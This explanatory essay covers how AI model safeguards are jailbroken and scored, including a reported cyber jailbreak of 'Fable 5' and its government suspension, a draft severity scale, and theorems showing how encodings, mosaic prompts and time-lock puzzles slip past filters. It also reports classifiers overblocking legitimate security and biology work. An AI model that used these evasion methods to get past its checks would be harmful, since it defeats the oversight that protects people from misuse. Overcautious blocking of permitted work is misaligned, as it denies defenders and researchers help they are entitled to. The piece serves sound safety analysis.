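Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

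The comparison is good evidence that this particular output was harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is, because a method that finds easy flaws in one program might find difficult ones in another. Ruling that out would require running the technique on harder code, and Anthropic describes no such test in its post. "Routine defensive work" is also a questionable description of the exploit demonstration. Defenders do write such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real, but Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category.

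The government's side is much harder to assess because its letter gave no details of the security concern, and as of 12 June Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. The public explanation came through press reports and a post on X by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Tech Jacks Solutions noted at the time that the government had published no primary document. It argued that the order was closer to a restriction on competition than to a security measure if open models could already do the same, but that Anthropic was understating the risk if the capability was new and dangerous. It thought the public record could not show which was true.

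AISI's findings may have been more worrying than Amazon's. According to a remark quoted by SiliconANGLE, two further days of testing had extended a jailbreak "to sometimes allow for multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls". Anthropic designed its cyber classifiers to stop such attacks, in which the model carries out several stages itself. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether AISI's result influenced the order. If it did, showing that other models could find the vulnerabilities from Amazon's testing would not address the government's concern.

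Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment. Its reported praise for the old safeguards is striking because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have a specific weakness.

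Outside critics mostly objected to the order. SentiSense's *US Bans Fable 5 Release Due to Alleged National Security Concerns* reports that cybersecurity researchers signed an open letter calling the order dangerous, and Tech Jacks Solutions reported more than 100 signatories. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no leading company could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

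The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. The agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try it on models from across the industry, and rate its severity. In this case, the process would have shown before the order whether weaker models could produce the same results. Instead, Anthropic did the comparison itself and published the full version only when the controls ended.

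### The new classifier

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government on a classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

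This figure is weak evidence about reworded versions of the technique. Rewording often got attacks past IBM's Granite models, but Anthropic's new classifier may generalise better, since the company says it targets the behaviour.

Although the new classifier was an improvement, Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In effect, the company widened the safety margin to stop something it considered harmless.

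### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have since begun drafting a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. The first public version, which Anthropic calls an early draft, scores jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts |
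| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

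Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak might be very hard to use but help a skilled hacker a great deal, or be easy to use but help very little. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick out the few results that work still needs the hacking expertise that the model was meant to replace.

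The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. However, if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and works on the first try.

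Once the provisional level is calculated, reviewers can raise it but never lower it. They might raise it if one output is severe enough on its own, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. A company can still choose low scores on the axes before the calculation, and a zero for capability gain removes the other three axes from consideration.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Researchers disclosed it in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw at that time, and assumes that no other tool or model could. The capability gain would be large, because the attacker would learn of an unpatched flaw in a huge number of systems.

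If someone used a jailbreak to get the same output from a model today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak would add no capability. The model's output would be the same as in the earlier case, but the tools available to everyone else have improved since then.

The example also shows why reviewers need discretion. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, even in 2021, and this would lower its total. But a single unknown flaw in software that runs almost everywhere could be a disaster. The draft says reviewers may have reason to raise the level when a critical vulnerability is newly found in widely deployed software.

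Amazon's jailbreak would also be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models produced the same results. The scale does not settle the dispute about the technique, because someone still has to decide whether to score the output in the report or the most dangerous output the technique could produce. The same prompt might give a large capability gain on harder code.

Another difficulty is that the baseline can move. If a rival's jailbroken model counts as an available tool, two companies could each score their own jailbreaks at zero by pointing to the other's model, and neither would have a reason to fix them. The comparison is more convincing when the other model needs no jailbreak, as Anthropic says was the case for Amazon's vulnerabilities.

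Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how fast to respond. It says it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe group, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

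### What overblocking costs defenders

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because serious misuse is rare, nearly all of those sessions were probably harmless. They were concentrated among people working in the blocked subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

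The lost answers matter most for difficult security work. If Opus 4.8 can find a flaw, a defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses little except time, and an attacker gains little from getting past the block. If only a Mythos-class model can find the flaw, blocking denies that model's help to both. Whether this favours defenders depends on whether they have another way to use the model and how soon attackers get an equivalent one.

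Interruptions can cause problems even in simple work. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* gives an example from Fable 5.1, the next version. When a user asked Fable to access a cloud server, the service treated the request as high-risk and sent it to Opus 4.8, even though Fable had set up the account for that server earlier. An agent that works for hours has many chances to trigger a block like this, and the weaker model then has to continue a task that the stronger one planned.

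The suspension was the most extreme case of overblocking. On 12 June, Glasswing's defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5. Organisations outside the initial group of US partners waited more than two weeks to regain access.

### Changes up to December 2026

Anthropic narrowed the safeguards in three main steps after the return.

| Date | Change | Reported reduction | Compared with |
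|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 before the update |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company consulted experts, rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now usually handles questions about symptoms or lab results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that handles cybersecurity requests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous and dual-use research, but does not say how often it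 misses such requests.

The September reduction came partly from a change of policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the model may now look for software vulnerabilities, but still may not develop exploits for them, do penetration testing or scan compiled programs for flaws. About two months after training a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, Anthropic allowed the kind of work that made up most of what the report described. A policy change like this can sharply reduce the number of blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

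Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the November figures, which come from Anthropic's early testing. The two 60% reductions in cyber blocks are not quite comparable, because the first covers only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second covers three products. If they were comparable, together they would leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the original number of blocks. The baseline for the first reduction may also include the extra false positives that the July classifier added, in which case some of the improvement only reversed that increase.

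*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 has fewer cyber fallbacks than Fable 5 and screens requests with an activation probe and a second check. Anthropic had tried a similar cascade on Sonnet 4.5.

Evidence that the narrower safeguards are still as strong comes mainly from Anthropic, which says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. For Fable 5.1, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had said that outside testers found no universal jailbreak. If "critical" means the same as it does on the severity scale, the newer claim does not rule out jailbreaks one level down, at CJS-3.

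Anthropic has also made it easier for defenders to get around the blocks legitimately. In August, its Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. By late November, teams could also apply for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Vetting provides information about identity and permission that a request's text lacks, so it can distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal where a better classifier could not. But teams must apply, which is easier for a large security firm than for a volunteer who maintains free software.

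For companies outside the programme, Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes. Users choose the code to scan and receive a list of findings, but cannot give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. The restriction makes it harder to ask for an exploit, but does less to control who learns about the flaws, because a customer could copy someone else's open-source code into a repository and scan it. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but the scan results alone cannot confirm ownership.

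## Proofs about what filters cannot catch

Developers patch the jailbreaks that testers report, and testers then find new ones. Theorists have tried to prove that no filter, their usual word for a checker of requests or answers, could end this cycle. A proof can cover every filter of a certain kind, including filters nobody has built yet. But it applies only where its assumptions hold, and some checkers now in use, such as exchange classifiers and activation probes, do not meet the assumptions of the best-known results.

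### Any answer could be in code

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, divide all possible texts into a permitted set P and the rest. A filter passes any text in P and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. They focus mainly on semantic filters, for which a text's membership in P depends on its meaning, not just its words.

One of their arguments concerns computer programs, which many models can write. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a user's files. For any program A, someone could write a new program that runs A in isolation and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files exactly when A finishes, so the checker would reveal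 whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

This matters less for a real service than it may seem. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no computer has, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that blocked every program it could not verify as harmless would never release a harmful one, but it would block many harmless ones.

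Their main theorem avoids the memory problem by considering only texts of up to n tokens. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible rewriting g that the user describes. It also assumes that a disguised harmful text is still harmful if the user can undo the disguise:

if x is not in P, and the user knows how to reverse g, then g(x) is not in P

Suppose the filter sees only the answer and cannot tell which rewritings the user knows. Then, by the theorem, P is either empty or contains every text of up to n tokens, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

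To prove this, suppose the filter permits "The train leaves at nine" and forbids some harmful text. A reversible codebook can turn the harmful text into the sentence about the train. The user may have given the model this codebook, so the sentence may encode the harmful text, and the filter has to forbid it. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

However, a codebook that turned a whole recipe into one sentence about a train would have to contain the recipe, so anyone who could write the codebook would not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and therefore need a general method, such as encryption. Encrypted text looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. A short list of code words is more practical for an attacker, and Anthropic's original output classifier could not reliably detect code words of this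 kind.

The theorem does not cover a filter that reads the question and the answer together, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such filters would still face the problem with programs.

### A secret in four permitted totals

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no disguise, which they call Mosaic Prompts. A user requests harmless pieces of a harmful text in separate conversations and then puts them together. They write this as

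w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where w is the forbidden whole, the e's are permitted parts, and S is the knowledge of how the parts fit together. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions, such as encrypting a file, also occur in ordinary software.

The same problem arises with confidential figures. Suppose a company's assistant is allowed to give the total salary of any three members of a four-person team, but never one person's salary. A colleague who wants to know Dev's salary asks for all four totals, each in a new conversation.

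| People included | Total, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 180 |
| Ana, Ben, Dev | 200 |
| Ana, Carla, Dev | 210 |
| Ben, Carla, Dev | 220 |

Each person is in three of the totals, so their sum, 810, is three times what the team earns. The team therefore earns 270, and Dev earns 270 − 180 = 90.

No salary can be worked out from only three of the totals. The first three, for instance, fit salaries of 50, 60, 70 and 90, but also 70, 50, 60 and 80. A checker that sees one answer at a time therefore sees no answer that reveals a salary. If it allows all the totals, together they reveal Dev's salary, and if it blocks them all, the assistant is useless for this task.

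The checker could permanently ban one of the four totals. This would stop the colleague but not Ana, who knows she earns 50. If the checker bans the last total, she can subtract her salary from each of the other three and find that Ben and Carla together earn 130, Ben and Dev 150, and Carla and Dev 160. Dev's salary is then (150 + 160 − 130) / 2 = 90. A checker with a record of earlier answers could refuse whichever total would complete the set, but it would also need information about what the user had learned elsewhere.

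Even if a service can answer only "yes" or "no", a user can in principle extract any text from it one bit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 16,000 conversations. Rate limits would make this slow, and the input check would have to let every request through without detecting its purpose.

Mosaic attacks also require the user to know S. Someone who can get only single letters from a model must already know the forbidden text to put them in order. Many harmful projects are less extreme, because an attacker may know roughly which parts are needed but not how to make them. The model might also explain the structure if asked about it in a harmless context.

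A service could avoid the problem by approving every input and output in advance, as with the customer service bot that has only three actions. Even then, someone would have to check what the approved answers reveal in combination, and Glukhov and colleagues expect that check to take unreasonable resources. They recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on ever better classifiers.

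### Measuring what harmless answers reveal

If the danger is in the combination, a yes-or-no verdict on each answer measures the wrong thing. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much closer a set of answers brings an attacker to the answer to a forbidden question. They define the leakage as

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after questioning the model.

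The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. When it is multiplied by p_after, the first rise scores 2.85 bits and the second 0.03 bits, using base-2 logarithms.

In the salary example, suppose the colleague initially thinks that each person earns one of ten amounts, from 40 to 130 in steps of 10, all equally likely and independent of what the others earn. The table shows how the colleague's belief in the correct figure for Dev changes as the totals arrive.

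| Totals seen | Belief that Dev earns 90 | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 |
| First | 10% | 0 |
| First two | 14% | 0.07 |
| First three | 33% | 0.58 |
| All four | 100% | 3.32 |

More than four-fifths of the leakage comes with the last answer. But that answer alone is no more revealing than the others, since none of the four totals would have raised the belief above 10% by itself.

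A limit on each answer therefore does not limit the total. For questions asked in separate conversations, the 2024 paper proves that

expected leakage from k answers ≤ k × ε + D

where ε is the most that any single answer can leak on average, and D measures how strongly the answers depend on one another once the forbidden answer is fixed. If D is zero, 100 answers that each leak at most 0.01 bits leak at most 1 bit together. In the salary example D is large, because the totals share the salaries of Ana, Ben and Carla.

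### What limiting leakage costs

Glukhov and colleagues borrow their defence from privacy research. Even after publishers removed names from personal data, researchers identified people from unusual combinations of other details. Differential privacy deals with this by adding controlled noise to the data or the answers, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person.

Their version for language models withholds answers at random. It releases an answer with probability

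t = ε / L

where L is the largest expected leakage from any single unfiltered answer. If L is below ε, the service can release everything. If L is 2 bits and ε is 0.5, it can release only a quarter of its answers. To keep 100 answers below 1 bit in total, ε has to be 0.01, so the service could release one answer in 200, even if D is zero.

If withheld answers are worth nothing to users, the service's usefulness falls to the same fraction t. A more selective defence could do better, but another theorem limits every defence that keeps leakage below ε. In simplified notation, the information that a harmless user can get from an answer is at most

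ε + H + I

Here H is the uncertainty that someone who knew the forbidden answer would still have about the user's own question, and I is the information that points an attacker towards permitted conclusions. The limit applies to the forbidden question and attacker that make H + I smallest.

H is large for someone asking about train times, because knowing how to make a weapon gives no information about trains, so the limit has no practical effect. H may be close to zero for a toxicologist whose question overlaps with a forbidden one. The theorem gives a mathematical reason for the false positives that biologists and security researchers experience.

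No service can calculate these quantities exactly, because it would need a complete list of forbidden questions and the beliefs of every possible attacker. According to the paper, checking all combinations of questions also becomes increasingly difficult. The definition is still useful for tests because it counts only what the model adds to the attacker's knowledge. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners similarly scores capability gain.

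Glukhov and colleagues ran their own test with multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 8B had flagged as unsafe, using the same guard to screen a larger model's inputs and outputs. A small attacking model asked the larger one harmless-looking related questions, then answered the original. For biology, the average leakage was 0.95 or 0.59, depending on the attacking model. An automated jailbreak that sought the answer directly scored 0.43 and 0.28. If leakage is calculated with natural logarithms, going from a blind guess among four options to certainty would score 1.39.

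The guard also flagged the harmless-looking questions less often. With the better-behaved of the two attacking models, it raised 0.03 flags per biology attack, although a typical attack had six exchanges. In one of the four comparisons, chemistry with the other attacking model, the advantage over the jailbreak could have been due to chance. Picking the right option from a list is much easier than carrying out a long procedure, so the test doesn't show that the pieces could be combined into a usable plan.

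### A puzzle the filter has no time to solve

The third result depends on the filter having much less computing power than the main model, as is usually the case. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there are models for which no such filter can catch every harmful prompt. They hide the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

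The standard puzzle consists of a number r, a number n that is the product of two secret primes p and q, and a number of steps t. To solve it, one squares r, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Suppose p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring r ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can skip most of this work. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and raising r to that power gives 2^4 = 16.

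In practice the primes are so large that nobody knows how to recover them from n in a reasonable time. Cryptographers also believe, without proof, that extra processors hardly help, because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one.

The proof uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt the harmful request. To anyone without the solution, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. A language model makes a random choice at each token, so a program can hide these bits in an innocent question by using them to make those choices. Ball and colleagues designed a way of choosing tokens that lets a reader who knows the program recover the bits exactly. The main model recovers them, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

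Stated more precisely, let G be any program that writes sufficiently varied innocent prompts, and let M be any model that takes about t steps per token. Suppose also that harmful prompts are rare among all possible prompts. If these time-lock puzzles are secure, there are a prompt writer G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′, slower than M by a moderate factor, such that:

- for every harmful prompt m, M′ responds to the text that G′ makes from m almost exactly as M would respond to m itself;
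- M′ almost always responds to prompts from G exactly as M would;
- no filter that takes far fewer than t^c steps can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G, except with a small advantage, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

A filter that blocked the harmful prompts would therefore block innocent ones about as often. The paper also proves stronger versions of this result under other assumptions. In the table, "feasible" means polynomial-time.

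| Version | What it needs | Filters it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | A model built to solve hidden puzzles | Input filters much faster than the model |
| Secret key | A secret shared by the model and the attacker | Any feasible input filter |
| Public key | A model that publishes an encryption key | Any feasible input filter |
| Output | Harm that may take far longer to recognise than to produce | Any feasible output filter, even one slower than the model |

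Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. If a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a model's text) can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can survive it too.

### How far the theorem reaches

M′ is an unusual model, because someone has to build it to look for puzzles in its prompts. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make clear in *Lecture 18* that the theorem does not show that any deployed model is open to such an attack. Their notes are from an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who co-wrote the paper.

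Ball and colleagues reply that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator without access to the model's parameters, has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it fails. They add that flaws that once looked artificial have later caused real damage. In 2016, an attacker used such a flaw to steal more than $60 million on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. This is a good argument against using an outside filter as grounds for certifying an untrusted model. It is less relevant to a company that trained its own model and has no reason to think that the model solves hidden puzzles.

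The gap in computing power also has to be very large. If c were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the version published at ICLR, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) observe that real guards are much smaller than the models they protect. Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters. But a guard that uses a hundredth of the main model's computing power may still be too powerful for the theorem to apply. The theorem depends on how many successive steps the guard can take, not on its parameter count.

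An answer checker also helps against the attack in the proof for input filters. The model there answers the decrypted request in the normal way, so the puzzle no longer hides anything from a checker that reads the answer. The theorem for output filters shows that such a checker can fail too, but only for a measure of harmfulness constructed for the proof, which may take far longer to apply than the filter can run. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A recipe for a chemical weapon in plain language is easier to recognise.

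The output result extends the 2023 argument about codes by removing the need for a shared secret. The earlier argument required a code that the user and the model knew but the filter did not. With a time-lock puzzle, the user can unlock the answer by computing for longer than the filter could. A chat service has to decide within seconds, so a user who leaves a computer running overnight has far more time.

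The published version adds small experiments with two guards, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard's input check. When the researchers encoded the prompts, 66% to 88% got past, depending on the encoding. These results show that small guards often can't read encoded text, as Bassani and Sanchez also found. But a guard could learn such simple encodings, so the results are weak evidence for a theorem about puzzles that a fast filter can't solve however much it is trained.

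Quanta Magazine reports that in follow-up work, a team led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley got forbidden information from models by hiding instructions in a form that the filters did not decode. Fairoze said they "didn't really use any actual cryptography", so the practical weakness does not depend on the theorem's assumptions.

### Equal power, shared computation and many sessions

Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model, and that spending on safety has to match or exceed spending on capability. This goes further than the proof, which rules out certain weak filters but does not show that a filter as powerful as the model would work. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that even such a filter might be open to attacks designed for it.

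They also explain why an equally powerful filter would be an odd solution. If developers could trust it, they could use it in place of the main model, and if they couldn't, they would first have to find a way to make it safe. The 2025 version of the paper makes the same argument against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use an AI without goals of its own to guard a more powerful one. But a model trained only to judge text might be easier to trust than an equally large one that has to follow all kinds of instructions. The main drawback would then be having to run two large models for every answer.

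Activation probes require less compute, and the theorems about filters that use only inputs and outputs do not apply to them. This does not prove that probes work, and according to the 2023 paper, guarantees for methods based on a model's internals could be hard to establish.

None of the proofs estimates how long an attacker would need to find a working attack. The theorem about codes applies equally to a filter that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes 100 hours, but the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a model. Disguises can also make the model's answers worse, though only slightly for the strongest models.

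Batch-level monitoring is the natural defence against attacks that combine permitted parts. It would probably detect one user asking for all four salary totals. It is much less likely to detect four people who each ask for one, or an attacker who sends some of the questions to a rival company's model and the rest to an open model on their own computer.
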